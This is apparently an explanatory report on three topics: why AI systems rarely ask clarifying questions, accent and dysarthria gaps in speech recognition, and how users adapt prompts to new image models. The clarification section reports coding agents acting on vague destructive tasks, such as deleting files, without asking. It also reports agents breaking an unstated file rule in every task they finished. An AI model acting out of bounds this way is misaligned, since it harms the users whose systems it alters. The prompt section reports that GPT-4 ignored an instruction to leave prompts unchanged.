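Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, examined whether training explains why models seldom ask for clarification. They took conversations between people in teaching, emotional support and persuasion, and had GPT-3.5 write the expert's next turn at each point. Its turns were 77.5 percent less likely than the human expert's to contain a grounding act, such as a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. They also compared Mistral, an open model, before and after training on people's preferences. In the emotional-support conversations, follow-up questions fell from 20 to 16 percent of turns, a drop small enough that chance could explain it, while acknowledgements such as "I understand"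 rose from 12 to 19 percent.

Such a fall probably happens because raters usually judge one reply at a time. Given a finished sales table and the question "Which quarter?", a rater will probably prefer the table, especially if they don't know which quarter the user meant. The question becomes useful only in the next reply, which the rater never sees.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants code that splits a text file into words. One reply gave code immediately, but the code also removed common words such as "the", although the user had not asked for that. Another reply first asked about the user's preferences. A language model that rated the replies for helpfulness scored the first one higher, even though the code was wrong.

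Models may also fail to ask about ambiguity that they can detect. Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models on 1,000 questions in *Knowing but Not Showing*. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80 percent. But many also called clear questions ambiguous, so they were worse at telling the two apart than that figure suggests. When the models simply received the question, even those most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5 percent of the time. Su and Cardie also blame the rewards used in training.

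### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu and colleagues tried to correct the incentive by scoring a reply on how the rest of the conversation goes. For each possible reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's score is the average, over these simulated continuations, of:

task success − length penalty + engagement rating

The length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1, and another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. Asking a question adds text, which lowers the score slightly, but the score rises by more if the user's answer leads to a correct result. In the word-splitting example, the reply that asked a question scored higher.

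They then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Compared with the original model, the version trained on whole conversations raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 percent. People took about 6 percent longer with the third version, which was the original model with an instruction to ask questions, and one participant complained that it asked the same questions "over and over".

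The trained model sometimes misjudged when to ask. In a separate question-answering test, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 15 percent for GPT-4o. However, it answered only 72 percent of the clear questions directly, versus 96 percent for GPT-4o.

Newer methods train models to decide when to ask and what to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. They use a separate reward to teach the model to ask only when the request is ambiguous. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asks about 86 percent of the time when instructions are vague, and chooses correctly between asking and answering in 84 percent of cases overall. These results suggest that models' habit of guessing comes at least partly from how developers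 train them, and that developers can change it.

### Whether current systems ask

In tests from 2026, AI systems differed widely in how often they asked for clarification. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

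The models that did ask tended to ask late. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43 percent of the way through a task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway. In another experiment, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information at fixed points in a task. On one set of tasks, agents that learned the missing goal a tenth of the way through solved 78 percent of the tasks at least once in three attempts. This fell to 50 percent if they learned it three-tenths of the way through, and to 40 percent if they never did.

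How often a system asks also depends on its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tested coding agents on maintenance jobs such as deleting old files or restarting a service. The same small OpenAI model asked in 32 percent of runs in OpenAI's own harness and in about 11 percent in another. Ji and colleagues suspect that the first harness has a dedicated tool for asking. If so, some of a model's apparent reluctance to ask results from a choice by the company that built the harness.

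The agents asked for clarification more often when it was unclear which file or service the user meant, but the possible damage from a mistake barely affected how often they asked. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would stay contained, and in 64 percent when it would affect shared or live systems. When the target was described most vaguely, only 8.6 percent of the actions they took were correct and within bounds.

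More recent models still ask few questions, and often about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on web tasks described by simulated users in their own words. The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24 percent of those questions concerned something the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't improve its average completion score, which went from 43 to 42 percent.

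Asking better questions would solve only part of the problem in these tests. When an agent did worse with a simulated user's request than with the original instruction, it had usually got wrong something the user had said. Unstated requirements alone explained 17 percent of these cases, with a share of 23 percent for simulated older users and 6 percent for simulated experts. If real users behave similarly, a system that doesn't ask questions is worst for the people who know least about what to specify. However, Li and colleagues warn that their simulated users may reflect stereotypes.

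Data from actual use are more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), while 13 percent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic sells the product and used Claude to classify the data. It acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

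Some gaps are hard for any system to ask about, because nothing shows that information is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on computer tasks with different kinds of information removed. When the missing information was a rule, such as a ban on opening certain files, agents finished 77.5 percent of the tasks and broke the rule in every one they finished. Full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised success from zero to only an estimated 3 percent. When the goal was missing, full answers would have raised success from 12.5 to an estimated 37 percent or so. A user who knows of an unusual rule therefore has good reason to state it at the start, however well the system has learned to ask.

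### When a guess costs less than a question

A system that asked about every uncertainty would be tiresome. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working on a task together rarely asked about ambiguous wording and usually acted on what they assumed it meant. Many guesses are also easy to undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible.

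A system should ask for clarification when answering the question would burden the user less than the expected burden of guessing, which is the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the burden it would cause. In the case of the manager's request, suppose the chatbot has a 20 percent chance of picking the wrong quarter, and answering a question takes the manager half a minute. If the manager always notices a wrong figure and can correct it in two minutes, guessing takes an average of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 minutes of the manager's time, slightly less than asking.

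Now suppose the manager misses one wrong figure in five, and each missed error causes an hour of extra work. A wrong guess then adds an average of (0.8 × 2) + (0.2 × 60) = 13.6 minutes of work. With a 0.2 chance of guessing wrong, guessing adds 0.2 × 13.6, or about 2.7 minutes, on average. Guessing now takes much more time than asking, mainly because of the missed errors.

The calculation so far assumes that the question is about the right thing. If only 24 percent of questions are, as in Li and colleagues' tests, the manager still spends half a minute answering, and 76 percent of the expected time lost to guessing remains. The total is 0.5 + (0.76 × 2.72), or about 2.6 minutes, barely less than the 2.72 minutes expected without asking.

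The chatbot could also give the January to March figure and say that it assumed calendar quarters. If this made the manager notice every wrong guess, the expected time lost would fall back to 0.4 minutes, less than the time a question takes. For many everyday requests, stating the assumption is therefore better than asking or guessing silently, as long as the user reads it.

Stating an assumption afterwards doesn't help if an agent has already deleted the wrong database. If recovering the data takes 100 hours, a half-minute question is worth asking whenever the chance of error is above one in 12,000. An agent following this rule would act without asking much less often when a mistake could do serious damage, but Ji and colleagues did not find this pattern in the agents they tested.

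## Voice assistants and the speakers they misrecognise

A voice assistant can get the words of a request wrong before it interprets their meaning. Speech recognisers make more mistakes with some accents, dialects and disabilities than with others, so some people have to adapt far more than others to be understood, and some can't adapt at all. Cerebral palsy, for example, can limit control of the muscles used in speech, and someone affected in this way can't simply decide to speak more clearly.

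### How researchers count recognition errors

The usual measure is the word error rate, which compares the recogniser's text with what the person said:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose someone says "set an alarm for six thirty" and the recogniser produces "set alarm for the sick thirty". It has deleted "an", inserted "the" and substituted "sick" for "six". Three errors in six spoken words give a word error rate of 50 percent. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100 percent.

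Word error rate gives all errors the same weight. In a six-word request to set an alarm, leaving out "an" adds 17 percentage points, and so does turning "thirty" into "thirteen", but only the wrong number makes the alarm go off at the wrong time. Studies of impaired speech often use the character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words and is usually lower.

### Black and white American speakers in 2020

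In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 19.8 hours of audio, with 2,141 clips from each group matched by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length. The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates, at 27 and 15 percent, and Apple's had the highest, at 45 and 23 percent.

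The averages understate how often the systems produced unusable transcripts. If a transcript is unusable when more than half its words are wrong, 23 percent of the transcripts of the Black speakers' clips were unusable, compared with 1.6 percent for the white speakers.

Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause. Recognisers of that period generally combined a language model, which predicts likely words, with an acoustic model, which interprets sounds. Vocabulary did not explain the gap, since the systems' vocabularies contained 98 to 99 percent of the words that each group used. The researchers also found 206 cases in which a Black speaker and a white speaker had said the same short phrase, such as "and my mother was a". Error rates on these phrases were still about twice as high for the Black speakers. This points to pronunciation and rhythm as the cause, and Koenecke and colleagues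 thought developers had probably trained the acoustic models on too few recordings of Black speakers.

One weakness is that the white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so region could explain part of the difference. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared speakers from a single region, the Pacific Northwest, who read from a word list. The 2022 versions of four commercial systems had average error rates of 15 percent for white speakers, 20 percent for African American speakers, 21 percent for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23 percent for Mexican American speakers. The study had only four speakers per group, so it is better evidence that a gap exists within one region than of how large it is.

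### How far the gaps have closed

Recognisers have become much more accurate since 2020, for Black speakers too. But their errors still fall unevenly. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine openly available models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans who all read from the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate with every model. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, made errors on 8.5 percent of Black speakers' words and 2.8 percent of white speakers' words. The gap is under six percentage points, compared with 16 in the 2020 interviews, but the ratio is three to one instead of about two to one. (Reading aloud is easier to recognise than conversation, so the improvement since 2020 is smaller than these figures suggest.)

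A smaller gap between groups doesn't always mean better recognition. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 had the most equal error rates, at 10.2 percent for Black speakers and 9.4 percent for white speakers. The Qwen model had a larger gap but made fewer errors for both groups.

Progress on accents has been erratic. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. For each set, they measured the gap in errors between a standard American or British accent and the accent with the most errors. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two sets. In one of those, the best model's word error rate was still 10 percentage points higher for Vietnamese-accented English than for American English. With only 16 systems, the study could have missed a slow improvement in the other six sets, but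 some newer systems were clearly worse on certain accents. On one set, Meta's MMS, which was built to cover more languages, had an error rate 65 percentage points higher than an earlier system's for speakers whose first language was Nkore, a language spoken in Uganda.

Ginjala and colleagues found a similar decline between two Whisper models. The medium-sized model made errors on 13.2 percent of the words in Indian-accented English, while the newer large-v3 made errors on 19 percent. About half of the newer model's errors were insertions, including whole phrases that nobody had said. In one case it turned advice to "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens".

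Current voice assistants show smaller gaps, at least for some widely spoken accents. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live answered spoken questions correctly. OpenAI's model was right 93.8 percent of the time for General American speakers, 91.2 percent for Indian English and 88.1 percent for Mandarin-accented English, so Mandarin-accented speakers got a wrong answer almost twice as often as General American speakers. Google's model scored about one percentage point higher for each group.

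Researchers have barely measured how well speech recognisers handle some other accents. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) provides a test for one of them. Open recognisers did much worse on this test than on a standard set of audiobook recordings.

The gaps are widest for people with dysarthria, a group of disorders that impair control of the muscles used in speech. According to *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), studies often find word error rates above 30 percent for moderate dysarthria and above 60 percent for severe dysarthria. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025) notes that between 2008 and 2023 the lowest error rates fell to a third of their earlier level for dysarthric speech, but to a fifth for other speech. The relative gap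 between the two therefore widened, although recognition improved for both.

### What misrecognised speakers do

Most of the evidence on how people respond to these errors is self-reported. For *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) had 30 African American users record their experiences with voice technology over two weeks. Twenty-eight said they changed how they spoke to get better results, for instance by speaking very clearly or avoiding slang. Twenty said having to do this bothered them, and 16 said it frustrated them. One participant objected to having to change "how I speak and who I am". Five blamed recognition errors on their own speech.

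The researchers selected people who already believed that the way they spoke caused errors, so the study can't show how common such changes are among Black users in general. It gives a better idea of what the experience is like for those who have it.

For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed a larger group of 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast. When a system failed to recognise them, 83 percent said they repeated themselves and 27 percent said they imitated the assistant's way of speaking. At the three sites where the survey offered these options, 71 percent said they slowed down and 60 percent said they changed their words. Half said they stopped using the technology, but everyone in the study also reported using voice technology regularly, so many of that half probably meant that they gave up on a particular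 device or task.

Some participants described changing their accent. One from the Gulf Coast said, "I put on my white voice when I use it". Another, in Atlanta, had learned to adjust their dialect for recognisers and wished they "could just speak normally". These people changed how they spoke and not what they were trying to do, but the change burdened them in a way that learning Graffiti did not burden Palm owners. A third participant reported feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language".

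Neither study had a comparison group, and speakers of standard English also repeat themselves to voice assistants. The surveys show that many people find adapting burdensome, but not how much more they adapt than everyone else.

Recorded behaviour confirms only part of these accounts. *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments* (Cohn and Mengesha, 2024) compared how people spoke to an imagined voice assistant, a stranger, and a friend or relative. The study had 19 speakers and 153 recordings (AIP Publishing, *Machine Listening*, 2024). The speakers talked more slowly and in a flatter tone to the assistant.

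The adjustment did not depend on how often speakers reported recognition errors. That suggests a general habit of speaking to machines, like the terse style customers use with chatbots. Earlier research had found that speakers of mainstream American English slow down for devices too. The experiment measured speed and pitch, so it cannot confirm the reports of switching accent. It also involved no recogniser, so it cannot show whether speaking slowly helps.

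### Training recognisers on impaired speech

Developers can reduce errors by training recognisers on the speech they handle badly. The Speech Accessibility Project collects recordings from people who have had a stroke or who have Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or ALS, a disease that gradually destroys muscle control. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) further trained a public recogniser on about 950 hours of these recordings, from more than 1,100 people. Their best entry in the project's 2026 competition had a character error rate of 7.8 percent, about half the organisers' baseline.

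They also tested one version on 124 people whose speech was not in the training data, grouped by how many errors a different recogniser made with them. These are the character error rates for sentences that were new to the model:

| Difficulty for a standard recogniser | Before training | After training | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| Moderate | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
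| Severe | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| Very severe | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

The speakers whom the system misrecognised most gained the most, without recording anything themselves. But a system that gets almost a third of the letters wrong is still a poor way to send a message, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether people could use it in practice.

Developers can repair an existing model instead of adding training data. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* also describes a repair to an older Microsoft speech model. The repair cut the gap in word error rate between the best-served and worst-served accents from 12.6 to 8.6 percentage points, and lowered errors for every accent group.

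Some people blame themselves when an assistant misrecognises them, so how it responds to a mistake also matters. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants* describes a proposal for assistants to explain errors without blaming the user. This would require no change from the speaker, though it would not make recognition more accurate.

### Personal recognisers and what they ask of the speaker

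A recogniser may need examples of a person's own voice if their speech is very unlike anyone else's. Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, built such a recogniser for himself. Strangers usually can't understand him and he types slowly, so conversations tended to end quickly. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes how he adapted two versions of Whisper to his European Portuguese.

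Condado wrote and recorded 765 short passages, 3 hours and 22 minutes in total, and trained the models on a desktop computer. The colleague then wrote 100 new sentences to test them. The word error rate fell from 30.4 to 12.4 percent for the large model and from 49.2 to 17 percent for the medium one. Condado now uses a phone app that recognises what he says and repeats it in a synthetic voice about two seconds later, for example when he orders a coffee.

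This is a single case, and few people with a speech disorder are also programmers. The accuracy figures come from sentences read aloud, although Condado and Lobo report that the app works well in ordinary conversation.

Other projects have needed far less recording. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) cites earlier research in which three to four minutes of speech gave most participants usable accuracy. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025) reports a character error rate of 7.3 percent for a recogniser adapted to one Hungarian speaker with a few minutes of their speech. The amount needed probably depends on how severe the impairment is and whether the person wants to dictate freely or give a few set commands.

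Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that set commands are much easier to recognise. For the 30 people in their training data whose speech the model still recognised least accurately, the character error rate was 5.8 percent on sentences these people had already recorded and 29 percent on new ones. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the way they chose the 30 exaggerates the contrast. Someone with a severe impairment might therefore get a voice assistant to work fairly well by recording the 20 requests they make most often.

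Recording speech takes work, and the recordings can reveal a health condition, which is why Condado kept all the processing on his own computer. But unlike someone putting on an accent, a speaker who makes recordings does it once, keeps their own way of talking, and may help others by sharing them. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 75.5 percent said they would give voice samples to improve recognition, and 63 percent said they would pay for a service that recognised their dialect better. Anyone who did both would supply the data and then pay extra for a service that other customers already get.

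### Whether the side with the lower cost should change

A simple way to decide who should adapt is to ask which side can do it more easily. For a single request, that is usually the speaker. Repeating "six thirty" takes two seconds, and people do the same for each other on a bad phone line.

The answer changes when the same failure keeps happening, because the speaker then has to adapt with every request, on every device, and that effort does nothing for the next person with the same accent. A developer who improves the recogniser does the work once, and Nguyen and colleagues' results show that the benefit extends to people the system has never recorded. Someone with severe dysarthria cannot choose to speak differently, so there is no speaker's effort to weigh against the developer's.

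The rule goes wrong if it simply adds up everyone's burdens. Suppose 200 people with a rare accent each lose ten minutes a year to recognition errors. Their total loss of about 33 hours would never justify a month of an engineer's time, so under the rule the 200 would have to keep adapting. The same reasoning applies to every small group, and a person with both an unusual accent and a speech disorder would lose out twice. A fairer rule would also limit the burden on any one person and give more weight to people who depend on speech because they can't easily type.

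Developers can easily overlook these costs if they judge a recogniser by its average accuracy. In this invented example, 90 percent of users have a mainstream accent, 10 percent have another accent, and everyone speaks equally often:

| | Mainstream accent | Other accent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate today | 5% | 25% | 7.0% |
| After work on the mainstream accent | 3% | 25% | 5.2% |
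| After work on the other accent | 5% | 10% | 5.5% |

A developer who wants the lowest average error rate would work on the mainstream accent, although speakers with other accents have far more to gain. Real tests create a similar incentive. Metzger and colleagues reviewed the developers' technical reports for the recognisers they studied and found that only 12 of 61 evaluations accounted for accent variety at all.

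A further problem is that an average taken from live use improves when people give up. If half the users with the other accent stopped using the assistant, the average error rate would fall from 7 to about 6 percent without any change to the recogniser. It would also fall if they instead learned to imitate the mainstream accent.

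## Rewriting prompts when the image model changes

Someone with a severe speech disorder may be unable to adapt to a speech recogniser, but most people who can write can reword a prompt. Users of image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions, often have reason to do so. The first picture often isn't what they had in mind, and a new version of the model may respond differently to the same words. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) measured how much people gain by adapting their prompts to a better model.

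### Copying a picture with an old or a new model

Jahani and colleagues ran their experiment in December 2023 with 1,893 people recruited online. They preregistered it, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Each participant saw one of 15 target images and had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts to reproduce it as closely as possible. Everyone earned $4, and those whose best image ranked in the top fifth earned another $8. The generator had no memory of earlier attempts, so each prompt had to describe everything the participant wanted.

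The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three systems, without saying which. Some used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and some used its successor, DALL-E 3. The rest used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which the language model GPT-4 rewrites each prompt before the image model receives it. Participants did not know that their prompts might be rewritten.

To score the copies, the researchers used CLIP, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. If *a* is the list for the target and *b* the list for the copy, then:

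similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the lists, treated as arrows, so that only their directions matter. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Two identical lists score 1. The same prompt can produce different pictures, so the researchers generated ten images for every prompt and averaged the scores.

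Images made with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than those made with DALL-E 2, a modest improvement of about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary). Participants using DALL-E 3 also wrote prompts that were 24 percent longer, and the difference grew over successive attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up about half the words in both groups' prompts, so the extra words probably added description rather than padding.

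### How much of the gain came from new prompts

Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on the other group's model to find out how much the longer prompts contributed. The table shows the change in similarity compared with running the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 2.

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | Baseline | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | No significant change | +0.0164 |

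Running the old prompts on the new model improved results by 0.0084. This model effect accounts for 51 percent of the total improvement. The rest is the prompting effect, the gain from writing prompts that suit the new model, which is 49 percent in an early version of the paper and 48 percent in the published one. The longer prompts did not improve DALL-E 2's results, so the extra detail was useful only with a model that could follow it.

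The exact split depends on how similarity is scored. With another measure, DreamSim, the model effect was 54 percent and the prompting effect 45 percent. When the researchers standardised the original scores within each image, the shares were 43 and 56 percent. The experiment also compared people who learned DALL-E 2 with other people who learned DALL-E 3, and nobody switched models. It therefore shows what is lost by using old prompts with a new model, but not how hard it is to give up old habits.

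Adapting prompts did not require special expertise. The prompting effect did not differ significantly between the worst and best results. Heavy users of generative AI and frequent programmers did worse on average than other participants. People who did well tended to build on their previous prompt instead of starting over.

This is a good case for asking the user to adapt. Participants kept the same goal, learned by trial and error in under half an hour, and got better pictures as a result. The model had no access to the target, so it could not supply details that the participant left out. But a different interface could have reduced the work. Midjourney, another image generator, lets users attach a picture to a prompt, which can convey details that would take many words to describe.

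### When a better model rewards more effort

Jahani and colleagues also describe the user's choice with a formula for the quality of the result:

Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

Here θ is the model's capacity to turn a prompt into an accurate picture, s is the user's skill at writing prompts, and x is the effort they put in. Both θ and s lie between 0 and 1, and exp(y) means e^y, where e is about 2.718. Quality rises towards a maximum of 1, but each extra unit of effort adds less than the last. Effort also has a cost of k per unit, so the user chooses the x that makes Q − kx as large as possible. At that point, one more unit of effort adds exactly as much quality as it costs:

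θs · exp(−θsx) = k

Solving this gives the best effort, x\* = ln(θs/k) / (θs), and the resulting quality, Q\* = 1 − k/(θs). Both formulas apply only if θs is greater than k, since otherwise no effort is worthwhile.

Suppose k is 0.1, the user's skill is 0.5, and an upgrade raises the model's capacity from 0.3 to 0.5.

| | Effort | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, with the best effort for it | 2.70 | 0.33 |
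| New model, with the same effort as before | 2.70 | 0.49 |
| New model, with the best effort for it | 3.67 | 0.60 |

The model effect is about 0.16 (0.49 − 0.33), and the prompting effect is about 0.11 (0.60 − 0.49). A user who kept writing prompts the same way would miss about 40 percent of the possible gain.

A further upgrade, to a capacity of 0.9, lowers the best effort from 3.67 to 3.34. Keeping the old effort would give a quality of 0.81, but the user does better to accept 0.78 and save the work. The prompting effect is now slightly negative.

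In general, the best effort rises with the model's capacity only while θs is below e times k. In this example the limit is 0.272, which the user reaches when θ is about 0.54. The paper's appendix gives the prompting effect of a small improvement in the model as (k/θ²s)[1 − ln(θs/k)], which becomes negative at the same point. An early version of the main text nevertheless said that effort rises with capacity, while the published version says only that it may change.

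The paper also assumes that k is close to zero, because writing another prompt is easy. Almost any usable model is then already past the limit, and the formula predicts less effort with DALL-E 3 than with DALL-E 2. But participants wrote longer prompts with DALL-E 3. The researchers intended the formula as an illustration, and it probably falls short because it treats effort as a single quantity. A better model can make it worth writing details that the old one would have ignored, even if the user needs less effort to get an acceptable picture.

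### What hidden rewriting did to the gain

DALL-E 3's automatic rewriting was meant to produce better pictures without extra work by the user, but in the copying task it led to worse results than DALL-E 3 produced without it. Rewriting by GPT-4 erased 58 percent of the improvement from the new model (95 percent confidence interval, 40 to 76 percent), leaving participants' scores only 0.0069 higher than those of DALL-E 2 users.

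Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added details or changed the phrasing in ways that did not fit the target. Extra detail may help someone who types "a dog" and wants an attractive picture, but it hurts someone trying to reproduce a particular dog. Rewriting had a similar drawback when Zhang and Yu applied it to customers' messages.

Hidden rewriting probably also makes it harder for people to learn from mistakes. If someone asks for an empty street and gets one full of cars, they can't tell whether the image model ignored the word "empty" or GPT-4 removed it. No participants in the experiment could see the rewritten prompts, so the results can't show how much of the loss came from hiding the rewrites and how much from bad rewriting. Showing people the new wording and letting them reject it would address both problems.

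OpenAI offered no way to turn the rewriting off at the time. For the group meant to use DALL-E 3 without it, the researchers added a hidden instruction for GPT-4 to leave prompts unchanged, but GPT-4 still changed some. The full effect of rewriting may therefore be somewhat larger than 58 percent.

### Designing a logo instead of copying a picture

The published version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* adds an experiment from summer 2025, in which 1,857 people designed logos with the same three systems. One brief described a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley in its logo. A language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared nearly 21 million pairs of logos and chose the logo in each pair that better met the brief. The researchers then used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn these choices into scores.

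DALL-E 3 users again wrote prompts about 25 percent longer, but this time the model accounted for 93 percent of the gain and the prompts for only 7 percent, which could be due to chance. Automatic rewriting did no measurable harm. The researchers conclude that adapting a prompt matters most when there is a definite target. With the numbers used above, their formula for open-ended work, Q = log(1 + (θ + s)x), also gives a small prompting effect, about 11 percent of the gain.

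However, the scores measured how well a logo met the client's brief, not how closely it matched what the participant had imagined. A participant might have written a longer prompt that successfully moved the pine tree to the left without improving the logo in the judge's view. Quality was also hard to define, and the judges who compared about 19,000 pairs often disagreed. The copying task is the better guide to whether prompts help people get what they intend, because everyone's intention was known.

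### How Midjourney users changed their wording

*Learning to Prompt* (Lin, 2025) used Midjourney logs to compare the 50 prompts that each of 500 regular users wrote before the release of version 4, in November 2022, with the 50 they wrote after it. After the release, they used words such as "realistic" and "detailed" less, because the new version made realistic, detailed pictures by default. They used more words for colours and photographic effects, which the new version handled better.

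Their prompts also became less like code and more like ordinary language. Lin's example is the old-style prompt "cat, blue shirt, sitting at table", which a user of the new version could write as "a cat wearing a blue shirt sitting at a table". The earlier style was partly a way to cope with a weaker model, and users began to drop it when they no longer needed it, as we would expect if they had adapted only their means and not their goals.

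Lin also ran old prompts on the new model and new prompts on the old one. Changes in the prompts accounted for 73 percent of the shift in the pictures, the model for 20 percent, and the combination of the two for 7 percent. These shares are not comparable with those from the copying task, because they describe how the pictures changed, not whether they improved. The 73 percent would also include any change in what users wanted after the upgrade, and Lin notes that people may pursue more complex goals as AI improves.

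Users also adapted their prompts within a single piece of work. One began with a book cover on a rainy beach, then placed it in the sand, added an hourglass and finally made the hourglass small. Lin uses an economic model of this process to estimate that people would need about four times as many prompts (313 percent more) if they had to write them all before seeing any results. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and at least half of the sessions in the data had only one prompt.

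### Whether prompting skill still matters

DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 are now old, and much of the newer evidence comes from models that produce text. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) found that detailed, structured prompts can hinder stronger models. It concludes that a prompt that works well for GPT-4o won't necessarily work well for GPT-5, and recommends testing prompts on the model that will be used.

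Instructions still make a large difference to results, but software can now write some of them. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) reports that automatically improving instructions for a particular model produced average gains of 22 to 29 percent for commercial models and Alibaba's Qwen models. Ready-made instructions were less reliable. On a reading comprehension test, one set cut a small Llama model's score from 0.207 to 0.048, while the automatically improved instructions raised it to 0.492.

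These results are consistent with the failure of rewriting in the copying task. Prompt2Skill fits its instructions to the model and the task, while GPT-4 had to rewrite each participant's prompt without seeing the target picture. Software can learn which wording a model responds to, but it can't work out what a user wants but hasn't said from the prompt's wording alone.

Users seem to be taking less care over their wording. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were more indirect, more fragmentary and less polite, and left more unsaid. This would make sense if better models required less effort from users, as the formula predicts beyond a certain point. But the people who shared conversations in 2025 may have differed from those in 2023, or used ChatGPT for different things.

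Some prompting skills therefore seem to stay useful longer than others. Knowing that a model needs the word "realistic" helps only until the next version, but being able to say what one wants remains useful, as Wen and colleagues' tests of research agents showed. A company that trains its staff in prompting would do better to focus on teaching them to describe a goal.

### What users lose when a company retires a model

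The formula for quality holds a user's skill fixed when the model changes, but some of that skill may not carry over. Suppose the earlier upgrade raises capacity from 0.3 to 0.5, but the user's skill falls from 0.5 to 0.3 because some of what they knew applied only to the old model. Capacity times skill is 0.15 before and after, so quality stays at 0.33. The user doesn't benefit from the better model until they relearn how to use it.

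Midjourney users have put a lot of work into documenting how each version responds to prompts. Lin describes websites that show how each version renders different styles, and a public spreadsheet that records which artists' names each version recognises. These guides need new entries whenever the company releases another version.

Many ChatGPT users objected when OpenAI changed the default model from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13 percent said they depended on GPT-4o for practical reasons. Users said they had learned its quirks, developed ways of prompting it and built their work around what it produced. Some objected mainly to losing the choice of model.

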